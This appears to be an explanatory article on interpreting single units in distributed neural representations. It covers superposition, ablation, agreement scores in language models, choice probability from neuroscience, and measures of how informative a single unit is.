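# Interpreting single units in distributed neural representations

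## What is a unit of a neural network, and what makes a representation distributed?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. A unit is any part of the network that produces one number, called its activation, for each input. In a network that processes text, a unit produces one number at each word. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, and nobody decides beforehand what a given unit will represent. Researchers have often tried to explain trained networks by working out what each unit does, one at a time. This is difficult because networks usually spread what they represent over many units.

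The most familiar unit is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's activation is also 0.666.

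### Units in transformers and LSTMs

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a shared channel that each component reads from and adds its result to. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. MLP blocks, the feed-forward part of each layer, work on every position separately, and each contains a hidden layer of neurons that is usually much wider than the stream. Each of these neurons is a unit, with its value read after the nonlinear function. A single coordinate of the residual stream is also a unit. An attention head outputs a list of numbers, so it is a component made up of many units. Learned features, which a second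 network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations, are units too.

Even a small model has many units. Pythia-1b, an open research model that Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) analyze in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. In total, it has about 131,000 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates.

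An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The memory is a set of cells that each hold one number. Three gates control each cell: the forget gate sets how much of the old content stays, the input gate sets how much new content enters, and the output gate sets how much of the content passes to the rest of the network. A cell holds its number unchanged across any stretch of words if the forget gate keeps everything and the input gate stays shut. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) examines a language model with two layers of 650 such cells. Each cell is a unit, and so is each gate value.

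### Local and distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the definitions that the field still uses. In a local representation, one unit stands for one entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Four units that are either on (1) or off (0) can store the same four concepts in both ways:

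| Concept | Local code (units A B C D) | Distributed code (units A B C D) |
|---|---|---|
| key | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| river | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| copper | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| Tuesday | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 |

If unit A is on, the concept must be "key" in the local code, but it could be "key" or "Tuesday" in the distributed code. Holding unit A at zero in the local code erases "key" and affects no other concept. In the distributed code, it makes both "key" and "Tuesday" ambiguous without erasing either. The pattern for "key" becomes 0 1 0 0, which fits "key" and "river" equally well, and "Tuesday" becomes just as hard to tell from "copper".

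A distributed code can represent more concepts than a local code with the same number of units. Four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns, but a local code can represent only four concepts with them. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note with the same title as the 1986 chapter, also describes a drawback. A local code can represent any set of concepts at once, but in a distributed code, different sets can produce the same pattern. The patterns for "key" and "copper" add up to 1 1 1 1, and so do those for "river" and "Tuesday".

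Olah's own examples are coloured shapes, borrowed from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. If the four distributed patterns in the table stand instead for a red circle, a red square, a blue square and a blue circle, in that order, then unit A is on for circles, B for red things, C for squares and D for blue things. Each unit has a plain meaning, though none identifies an object by itself. Olah calls this composition, and argues that people use "distributed" both for this strategy of building objects out of shared properties and for the different strategy of representing more unrelated things than there are units. The patterns alone therefore don't show whether one unit in a distributed code makes sense, because that depends on what the code is for.

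A representation can be distributed within one part of a network rather than across all of it. Hinton and his co-authors expected different modules to handle different kinds of content, with distributed patterns inside each module. They called this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

### Polysemantic units, superposition and privileged bases

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, as unit A does to keys and Tuesdays. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the unit's activation affect the network's behaviour for each of those things. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, and the leading explanation is superposition.

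*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature, roughly a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in the space of activations. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with *n*. In superposition, a network uses these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions, with some overlap between features.

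In their smallest demonstration, Elhage and colleagues train a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features are present most of the time, the network represents the two most important and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also produces a false signal of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. A nonlinear function with a threshold can filter out a signal of that size, provided that several features seldom appear together, because their errors would add up. This is why superposition works better when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues said it is unclear how far such toy results carry over to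 real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

We have reason to expect a coordinate to be meaningful only if the architecture gives it special standing. Word embeddings, the vectors in which a model first stores its words, fail this test. If we multiply them all by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, even though every coordinate is different. There was therefore no reason to expect the original coordinates to be meaningful. The same change isn't possible in an MLP block, because the block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for coordinates in such a basis. By the same test, the memory of an LSTM has a privileged basis, since its gates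 act on each cell separately, but the residual stream does not. A privileged basis encourages features to align with single units, while superposition works against this alignment.

Coordinates without this special status can still matter to a model's performance. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven language models and selected the 1% of residual-stream coordinates that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences of a given type. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on that type by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for a random 1%. The average drop ranged from 0.76 points in one model to 20.91 in another. Because the comparison was with random coordinates, not with arbitrary directions selected by the same test, it doesn't show whether the axes themselves are special.

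Polysemantic units can occur without superposition, even in a network with plenty of room for its features. Suppose two units store just two features, of strengths *p* and *q*, with unit A at *p* + *q* and unit B at *p* − *q*. Both units respond to both features, but the features lie at right angles in two dimensions, and half the sum and half the difference of the units recover them perfectly. A privileged basis does not rule this out. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that the random weights at the start of training make some features collide on the same neuron, which can lead to polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features. The cause matters for anyone hoping to fix polysemantic units, because a change of coordinates can cleanly separate features that are merely rotated, but not features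 that outnumber the dimensions.

### The agreement task

To study what one unit contributes, it helps to have a behaviour that a single number can score. Subject-verb agreement is the one that researchers have followed down to single units in both LSTMs and transformers. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned it into a test with sentences like this:

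> The keys to the cabinet are on the table.

The verb must agree with the plural "keys", but the singular "cabinet" is closer to it. Linzen and colleagues call an intervening noun of the opposite number an agreement attractor. A program that matched the verb to the most recent noun would get every sentence of this kind wrong. Their own LSTM, trained specifically to predict the verb's number, erred in only 0.83% of all cases. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, its error rate was 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. The test needs attractors to be difficult, because a version of the network that was given only the nouns still got about 95% of ordinary sentences right.

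An ordinary language model can take the test without special training. The experimenter feeds it "The keys to the cabinet" and compares how strongly it favours each form of the next word. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, define the agreement score as

*q* = *s*(are) − *s*(is),

the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. A positive *q* means a correct choice. Yao and colleagues use the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. If *s* is the raw score that the model converts into a probability, this is the same quantity, because log *p*(word) equals *s*(word) minus a constant that both verbs share, and the constant cancels. The fully trained Pythia-1b had an average score of 3.48 on sentences of this form, which makes the right verb typically about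 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Such a score also registers small effects. Altering one unit may take *q* from 3.5 to 3.3 while the model goes on choosing "are", and a count of right answers would miss it.

### Responding, predicting and mattering

Given a score, one can ask three separate questions about a unit: what it responds to, what an observer can infer from it about the output, and what changes when somebody alters it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar distinction between the information a network represents, the information it uses, and the role a component plays in using it.

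To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher varies the input, for instance by swapping "keys" for "key", and watches the activation. A clear response does not show that anything later in the network depends on it. Hu and colleagues point to human vision, where experimenters can read off an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, although only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see.

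What a unit tells an observer about the output is often put as a correlation. If *a* is the unit's activation and *q* the agreement score, both recorded over many sentences, then

*r* = cov(*a*, *q*) / (sd(*a*) × sd(*q*)),

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together, and sd is the standard deviation. The result lies between −1 and 1. Its square is the share of the variation in *q* that a straight-line prediction from *a* accounts for, so a unit with *r* = 0.1 accounts for 1%. The measure overlooks relations that are not straight lines. It is also silent about causes: a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero could follow the subject's number perfectly, correlate strongly with the score, and have no effect on it.

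Finding out what a unit changes requires an intervention. The most common is ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with a fixed value, so that it no longer depends on the input, and measures the output again. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a reference set of inputs. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 on every input, and later layers rely on that value. The activation carries no information about the input, yet zero ablation may severely damage the output. Mean ablation would leave the output unchanged because the unit's average is also 3.

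*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and setting a unit to zero can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean ablation because it removes only what varies across the reference inputs and keeps what is constant. But in the image classifiers of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages, probably because a ReLU unit is often exactly zero and may seldom take its average value. The size of an ablation effect always depends on both the unit and the replacement value.

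Even a large effect from silencing a unit does not show what the unit was doing. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song immediately, while permanent damage to the same region caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits.

### The puzzle of weak correlations

Suppose each unit in a network correlates only weakly with the output, as happens when the output is the sum of many small contributions. Is there anything to interpret in a single unit?

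According to Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, the tradition that began with Hinton and his co-authors holds that cooperation among neurons is essentially irreducible, so the object of study is the whole vector of activations rather than single neurons. Hinton and his co-authors warn in their 1986 chapter that even people who wire up a network by hand may only think they understand it, if its behavior depends on the whole pattern of influences among its units.

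But a weak correlation applies only to one output over one set of inputs. A unit that encoded whether the subject is singular or plural would barely correlate with a model's predictions over ordinary text, where most next words are not verbs that must agree with a subject, but it could still determine whether the model predicts "is" or "are". Similarly, the unit for "red" in the four-unit code never identifies an object by itself, but its meaning is clear. Lakretz and colleagues tested for units that encode number by setting each unit of their LSTM to zero in turn. They reasoned that if only a few units encoded the subject's number, ablating one of them should drastically reduce accuracy. If no single deletion had mattered, the units might still have had meanings, but shared among too many units for the loss of one to noticeably reduce accuracy.

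## How can many units determine an output when each one correlates with it only weakly?

A unit whose correlation with an output is 0.05 accounts for 0.25% of the output's variance. A correlation this weak can arise because the output is the sum of very many units, because the units share most of their information, because the unit is seldom active, or because it matters only in combination with another unit. We can conclude different things about the unit in each case.

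### Many small contributions

Let the output *y* be the plain sum of *N* units that vary independently, each with variance σ². Unit *k* shares no variation with the other terms, so its covariance with the sum is just its own variance, σ². The variance of the sum is *N*σ². The correlation is therefore

*r* = σ² / (σ × σ√*N*) = 1/√*N*.

With 10,000 units, each has a correlation of 0.01 with the output and accounts for one ten-thousandth of its variance. Yet raising one unit by 1 raises the output by exactly 1, regardless of the other units' values. The correlation is small only because the other 9,999 terms vary at the same time. Such a unit can have a clear meaning even though ablating it alone would barely change the output, which is one reason to ablate units in groups.

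When the units are uncorrelated, their shares of the output's variation add up to 1, whether the weights are equal (1/*N* each) or unequal. This limits how many units can correlate with the output at a given strength. At most 400 mutually uncorrelated units can each correlate 0.05 with the same output, because 400 × 0.05² = 1. If a researcher finds more than 400, some of them must be correlated with each other.

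### Variation that units share

Suppose that each of *N* units has variance 1 and correlates *r* with the output *y*, and that any two of the units correlate *c* with each other. How well does their average, *ā*, follow the output? Each unit has covariance *r* × sd(*y*) with the output, so the average has the same covariance. The variance of the average collects *N* variances of 1 and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *c*, all divided by *N*²:

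var(*ā*) = [*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*c*] / *N*² = [1 + (*N* − 1)*c*] / *N*.

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

corr(*ā*, *y*) = *r*√*N* / √(1 + (*N* − 1)*c*).

For *r* = 0.05, the formula gives these values:

| Units averaged | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.01 | *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
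| 10,000 | impossible | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Averaging removes the variation private to each unit and leaves the variation they share. As *N* grows, the correlation approaches *r*/√*c*, the correlation between the shared part and the output. With *c* = 0.01, it never passes 0.50 however many units we add, because three quarters of the variance in the shared part is unrelated to the output.

Correlations between units can matter even when they are tiny. One MLP layer of Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons. If each correlated 0.05 with the agreement score (after flipping the sign of those that correlate negatively), the average correlation between two neurons would have to be at least 0.0024, because otherwise the formula would give a value above 1. A correlation of that size is too small to notice by looking at a single pair.

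A unit in such a population carries a noisy copy of a signal that many others also carry. We can interpret the unit by finding out what the shared signal tracks, but we then learn little that is specific to that unit, since another could take its place.

The plain average is the best linear combination only when the units are interchangeable, as they are here. When they differ, subtracting one unit from another can remove their shared noise and expose a signal. In *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024) found, both in theory and in recordings from the retina, that weak positive correlations between the random fluctuations of similar cells reduced the information the cells carried about the stimulus, while strong ones increased it. Positive correlation makes the sum of two cells' responses noisier and their difference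 less noisy. When the correlation is strong enough, the information gained from the difference exceeds the information lost from the sum.

### Units that are rarely active

A unit that is rarely on can correlate weakly with an output even if the output always occurs when the unit is on. Suppose the unit is on for 0.1% of inputs, and the output occurs 10% of the time when it is off. The correlation between two on-off quantities is the difference between the output's probabilities with the unit on and off, multiplied by sd(unit)/sd(output), which here gives 0.9 × 0.0316/0.301, or about 0.09. If the unit were on for half of all inputs, with the same two probabilities, the correlation would be about 0.90.

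The link between unit and output is equally strong in both cases, but the correlation averages over all inputs, and the rare unit is off for 99.9% of them. When the unit is on, it predicts the output perfectly, so a weakly correlated unit can still be informative. However, it explains few of the output's occurrences. In 10,000 inputs, the output would occur about 1,009 times, and the unit would be on for only 10 of those. Other measures of informativeness treat rare units differently.

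### Units that matter only in combination

In exclusive-or, the output occurs when exactly one of two units, A and B, is on. If all four combinations are equally common, the output occurs half the time when A is on and half the time when it is off, so A has zero correlation with the output. The same is true of B, yet the two units together determine the output completely. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, write the states as +1 and −1, which makes the output equal to minus the product of the two units. The product therefore has a correlation of −1 with the output.

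The zero correlation also depends on the choice of inputs. If B is on for 90% of them, A's correlation with the output is −0.8, although the network has not changed.

Yang and colleagues also describe a more natural case, a model of a visual neuron that responds to edges at a particular angle. Its response is positive when the light side of the edge is on the left, for example, and equally negative when light and dark are swapped. If both versions are equally common, the average response is zero at every angle, so the average carries no information about the angle. The size of the response, ignoring its sign, still depends on the angle, and a later stage can recover this information by squaring the response. Which side is light is a nuisance variable, meaning a property of the input that changes the response but is irrelevant to the task.

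A correlation of zero therefore doesn't prove that a unit is irrelevant. In exclusive-or, we can say what A detects, but its effect on the output depends on B. Finding units that interact this way is laborious because a layer of 8,192 neurons has about 33.6 million pairs and far more groups of three.

### Choice probability

Neuroscientists encountered weak correlations when they recorded single neurons in animals making decisions. In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (1996), Britten, Newsome and colleagues analyzed 299 neurons from four monkeys. The neurons were in area MT, a region of the visual cortex where most neurons respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion. The monkeys watched a patch of dots in which some moved together and the others appeared at random positions. They reported with an eye movement which of two opposite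 directions the dots were moving in. When few dots moved together, a monkey often gave different answers to the same kind of stimulus on different trials, and the neuron's firing also varied.

Britten and colleagues tested whether a neuron's firing varied with the monkey's choice by taking trials with the same stimulus condition and sorting them by the monkey's answer. Differences in stimulus condition therefore cannot produce the relation. The choice probability is the probability that the neuron fired more on a random trial where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on a random trial where it chose the opposite one. A value of 0.5 means no relation, and 1 means the firing always predicts the choice.

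The average choice probability was about 0.55. Neurons fired about 7% more, on average, when the monkey chose their preferred direction. Only 25% to 29% of neurons, depending on the stimulus, differed significantly from chance when tested alone, but the effect across the whole sample was highly significant. Because the relation was weak in each neuron but widespread, Britten and colleagues concluded that the decision probably depends on signals pooled from many neurons.

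Theorists mostly work with a related quantity, the choice correlation. They assume that the brain first forms a continuous estimate of the stimulus and then compares it with a threshold to choose an answer. The choice correlation (CC) is the ordinary correlation between a neuron's activity and that estimate, with the stimulus held fixed. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, give the conversion for weak relations when both answers are equally common:

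choice probability ≈ 1/2 + (√2/π) × CC.

A choice probability of 0.55 thus corresponds to a choice correlation of about 0.11, or 1.2% of the variation in the estimate.

If neurons are uncorrelated with each other, no more than about 80 of them can each correlate 0.11 with the same estimate. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* (Parker, 2013) points out that a 1 × 1 × 2 millimetre block of cortex may contain 100,000 to 150,000 neurons. If only 80 of them had this correlation, an experimenter lowering an electrode into the block would almost never hit one, so the assumption of independence must be wrong. Parker cites measured correlations of 0.15 to 0.18 between MT neurons, and modelling that used them to estimate a pool of 50 to 100 neurons. With realistic settings, that modelling could not reproduce the choice probabilities as high as 0.67 to 0.75 found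 in some studies of other tasks.

A neuron's choice probability can also change with the stimulus. Chicharro and colleagues reanalyzed the MT recordings, in which 107 neurons had enough data to compare different stimuli. Among the 74 whose choice probability averaged above 0.5, it rose when a clearer stimulus made one answer much more common than the other. Some increase follows from the arithmetic alone, because the conversion factor grows as the answers become unequal. The measured increase was larger, and it was steeper for motion in the neuron's preferred direction.

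### What a linear readout implies

Haefner and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, worked out how choice probabilities depend on the weights with which the brain reads its neurons. In the standard model, the estimate is a weighted sum of activities, *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …, and nothing flows back from the decision to the neurons. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, set out the steps for the choice correlation. The covariance of neuron *k* with the estimate is the sum of its covariances with every neuron, including itself, each multiplied by that neuron's weight. If the matrix **Σ** holds all these covariances and **w** holds the weights, this sum is the *k*-th entry of **Σw**. The variance of the estimate is **w**ᵀ**Σw**,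 so

CCₖ = (**Σw**)ₖ / (σₖ √(**w**ᵀ**Σw**)),

where σₖ is the standard deviation of neuron *k*. The neuron's own weight is only one of the terms in the numerator.

Suppose two neurons each have variance 1 and correlate 0.5 with each other. If the weights are 1 and 0, the estimate is the activity of the first neuron. The second neuron contributes nothing to the estimate, but its choice correlation is 0.5. If the weights are 1 and −0.5, the second neuron's covariance with the estimate is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0, so its choice correlation is zero even though the readout uses it. The second neuron cancels part of the noise that the two neurons share, and without it the variance of the estimate would rise from 0.75 to 1.

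In *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014) simulated this on a larger scale, with 1,000 model neurons that responded to the direction of the animal's own movement. The decoder gave half of the neurons a weight of zero. When neurons with similar preferences also had similar noise, the zero-weight half still had choice probabilities that differed from chance, and stronger noise correlations made them larger. Without correlations between the halves, neurons in that half were related to the choice only if the decoder gave them some weight.

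Gu and colleagues then compared both mechanisms with recordings from MSTd, a cortical area that combines visual motion with balance signals from the inner ear. Some of its neurons prefer opposite directions for the two senses. When the animals judged direction from vision alone, these neurons tended to fire more before choices *against* their visual preference. Correlated noise alone could roughly reproduce this pattern, and so could a readout that treated each neuron's activity as evidence for the direction it preferred in the balance signal. The readout explanation fitted other features of the neural and behavioural data substantially better. Researchers can therefore learn about the weights from choice probabilities, provided that they have other evidence about the shared noise.

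### Sensitivity and optimal decoding

Pitkow and colleagues (2015), in *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?*, asked why single neurons predict choices as well as they do. Their explanation builds on what happens when the weights are the best possible ones. Let f′ₖ be the change in neuron *k*'s average response for a small change in the stimulus, and let **f′** be the list of these changes for all neurons. The best linear weights are proportional to **Σ**⁻¹**f′**, which favours neurons that respond strongly to the stimulus and corrects for shared noise. When we put these weights into the formula, **Σ** and its inverse cancel, and what remains is

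CCₖ = (f′ₖ/σₖ) / √(**f′**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**f′**) = *d*′ₖ / *d*′.

Here *d*′ is sensitivity, the distance between the average responses to two stimuli divided by the standard deviation. The numerator is the sensitivity of the single neuron, and the denominator is the sensitivity of the animal's behaviour, which equals that of the whole population under optimal decoding. The pattern of shared noise, **Σ**, no longer appears in the formula, so an experimenter can test the prediction without measuring it, by recording neurons one at a time.

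If two independent neurons have sensitivities of 3 and 4, for example, the best combination has a sensitivity of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the choice correlations are 0.6 and 0.8. If *N* neurons are independent and equally sensitive, the population is √*N* times as sensitive as one of them, and each choice correlation is 1/√*N*, as it was for the plain sum. This makes the findings in MT puzzling, because a large population read in the best way should have choice correlations too small to detect.

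Pitkow and colleagues offered two explanations. In the first, the brain decodes the population badly, ignoring the correlations between neurons, so a few large patterns of shared noise dominate the decision. In the second, decoding is nearly optimal, but part of the shared noise, known as information-limiting correlations, looks exactly like a change in the stimulus. These correlations arise naturally when a large population receives its input from a smaller one. Noise in the input travels through the same connections as the signal, so adding more neurons downstream cannot average it away.

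*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, a 2026 paper, restates the mathematics, which goes back to Moreno-Bote and colleagues. The covariance is **Σ**₀ + ε**f′f′**ᵀ, where **Σ**₀ is noise that a large enough population can average away and ε is the strength of the noise that imitates the signal. Let *I*₀ be the information (the square of *d*′ for a stimulus change of size 1) that the population would have without the second term. The actual information is

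*I* = *I*₀ / (1 + ε*I*₀),

which can never exceed 1/ε.

If 10,000 neurons have independent noise and each contributes information of 0.01, then *I*₀ = 100 and each neuron's choice correlation is √(0.01/100) = 0.01. Adding information-limiting noise with ε = 1 reduces the information in the population from 100 to 0.99, but barely changes the information in a single neuron, which falls from 0.01 to 0.0099. Each neuron's choice correlation rises to √(0.0099/0.99) = 0.1, close to the typical value in MT. The correlation between any two neurons is only about 0.01.

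Pitkow and colleagues found that choice correlations in MSTd, and in deeper structures that process balance signals, were consistent with nearly optimal decoding with information-limiting noise. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports more direct signs of such noise in recordings of hundreds of neurons in the visual cortex of mice, where noise correlations reduced information even within the recorded groups. A conference abstract, World Wide's *Downstream Decoders*, gives evidence against this from recordings of up to 50,000 neurons in the same area. A decoder could use these recordings to distinguish orientations only 0.35 degrees apart, a difference almost 100 times finer than mice can detect in behavioural tests. If so, noise in this area does not limit the animals' performance, and the information must be lost later.

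The theory gives no simple way to count the neurons used to make a decision. Wohrer and Machens (2015), in *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration*, note that a readout can become more sensitive either by using more neurons or by adding up their activity for longer, so sensitivity alone cannot distinguish the two. Combining sensitivity with choice signals can distinguish them, but without further assumptions this requires recording at least as many neurons at once as the readout uses.

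### When a correlated neuron has no influence

Choice correlations can mislead about which neurons contribute to a decision. In monkeys judging the direction in which they are moving, neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) predict the choice much better than neurons in MSTd. But Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues note that inactivating MSTd impairs the monkeys' performance, while inactivating VIP does not. Their model could explain the data with the brain giving VIP either too much weight or too little, depending on the structure of the noise. The inactivation results are not conclusive either, since the brain may change how it weights the remaining areas when one is inactivated.

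Feedback can also make neurons correlate with the choice even if the decision ignores them. If a monkey expects leftward motion before the stimulus appears, it may be more likely to answer "left", and signals from elsewhere in the brain may also increase the firing of neurons that prefer leftward motion. The derivation by Haefner and colleagues assumes that this doesn't happen. Parker describes evidence that feedback accounts for at least part of the choice-related firing, although Britten and colleagues found the correlation with choice within 50 milliseconds of the neuron's first response. Agreement with the optimal prediction doesn't settle whether feedback is responsible, because, as Yang and colleagues warn, noisy feedback can push the neurons in the same direction as a change in the stimulus would and so be mistaken for information-limiting noise.

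The relation between neurons' activity and choices can also be present in one animal and absent in another. Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, trained two monkeys to judge textures and recorded from two early visual areas, V1 and V2. Activity in both areas predicted the choices of one monkey but not those of the other. The optimal theory requires the strength of the relation to follow the neurons' sensitivity, but it did not when they compared these results with an earlier task in the same monkeys. They concluded that the relation is unlikely to directly reflect the formation of the decision. Two monkeys are too few to support that conclusion for the brain in general, but the results are a good reason not to treat a choice correlation as a sign of influence without other evidence.

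### What carries over to artificial networks

A trained artificial network normally produces the same activations each time it receives the same sentence. If we hold the whole input fixed, as experimenters try to do with a stimulus, neither the unit nor the output varies, so the choice correlation is undefined. All the variation must come from changes in the input.

The theory can accommodate this, because Yang and colleagues define the choice correlation with only the *relevant* property held fixed, while nuisance variables change freely. They tested this version on monkeys that judged whether the orientation of a striped pattern came from a wide or a narrow range. The width of the range was the relevant property, and the orientation was a nuisance variable. The choice correlations of V1 responses, and of their squares and products, were close to those predicted for optimal decoding. Estimated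 decoding efficiency was 0.96 in one monkey and 0.75 in the other. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the data to remove correlations in the neurons' internal noise, the result stayed the same. When they shuffled away the correlations that came from the changing orientation, the relation for squares and products nearly disappeared. In this task, variation in the inputs played the role that noise in the neurons usually plays in the theory.

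In the agreement task, the relevant property is the number of the subject, and everything else in the sentence is a nuisance. Holding the number fixed makes a large difference to the correlation between a unit and the agreement score (taken throughout as "are" minus "is"). Suppose the number is +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Suppose also that a unit equals this number plus random variation of variance 1, and that the score equals three times the number plus unrelated variation of variance 1. Over a balanced mixture of singular and plural sentences, the unit and the score have a correlation of 0.67, because both follow the subject's number. Among plural sentences alone, their correlation is zero.

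For a linear readout, the formula for the choice correlation follows from algebra, whatever the source of the variation. An LSTM's agreement score is a linear readout of its last layer, and the researcher can look up the weights instead of inferring them. For a unit in an earlier layer, the formula is at best an approximation, because there are nonlinear steps between the unit and the score.

The optimal prediction is harder to justify. It requires weights that suit both the task and the variation in the test sentences, but a language model learns its weights by predicting all kinds of words in ordinary text. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that a mismatch in animals may mean only that the experiment's nuisance variation differs from what the brain has learned to handle. The simplest version of the theory also assumes that the pattern of variation is the same on both sides of the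 decision, but singular and plural sentences may differ in more than their averages. The network also has no noisy sense organ to limit its information, because the subject's number is explicit in text like "The keys to the cabinet". Shared variation can still have the same effect as a change in number, however. If singular attractors push many number units towards "singular" together, averaging over those units won't remove the error.

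Feedback from the choice is easier to rule out in a language model. Computation runs from input to output when the model scores the next word, and the chosen word can affect activations only at later positions. But shared inputs can make a unit correlate with a score that it does not affect.

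## How is the informativeness of a single unit measured?

The rare unit described earlier is on for 0.1% of inputs, and the output always occurs when it is on. Its correlation with the output is nevertheless only 0.09. Other measures rate the same unit anywhere from worthless to perfect. Four counts, given here for 10,000 inputs, are enough to calculate them all:

| | Output occurs | Output does not occur | Total |
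|---|---|---|---|
| Unit on | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Unit off | 999 | 8,991 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 8,991 | 10,000 |

The calculations are the same if we replace the output with a property of the input, such as whether the subject is plural. We can call either one the target.

### Averages and rankings

For a target that is either present or absent, the correlation simplifies to

*r* = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

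Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the unit's average activations with the target present and absent, σ is its standard deviation over all inputs, and *p* is the target's frequency. Correlation is high when a unit's activation rises and falls with the target across all inputs. It gives lower scores to units that are rarely active, and a few extreme activations can dominate it.

The class selectivity index, which *On the importance of single directions for generalization* adapted from neuroscience, compares averages only:

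selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

μ_max is the average activation for the class with the highest average, and μ_rest is the average over all other classes. The index is 0 if every class has the same average and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. The rare unit is on only when the output is on, so its index is 1.

A unit can have a selectivity index of 1 even if it hardly ever fires. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives the example of a unit that responds to ten images of cats and to nothing else, which has an index of 1 but a precision of only 0.11. The definition of precision used here must count more images than those ten.

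The index also depends on where zero lies on the activation scale. If a unit's activation is always 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, its selectivity is 1. Adding 10 to every activation lowers the index to 1/21, or about 0.05, although the unit still separates the two classes perfectly. Negative activations, which LSTM cells can have, can push the index outside its usual range. For example, class averages of 1 and −0.5 give a selectivity of 3.

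A unit can score low on selectivity even if it carries a little information about every class. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* reports that batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, lowered the selectivity of units in image classifiers but raised the information they carried about the class. Two researchers who each used only one of these measures would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether batch normalisation makes single units more informative.

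The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve depends on the order of the activations. It is the probability that a random input with the target activates the unit more than a random input without it, with ties counting half:

area = P(*a*₁ > *a*₀) + ½ P(*a*₁ = *a*₀).

Choice probability, used in neuroscience, is the same area under the ROC curve, with the animal's choice as the target. For the rare unit, the area is 10/1,009 + ½ × 999/1,009 = 0.505, barely above chance, because nearly every comparison is a tie between two zeros.

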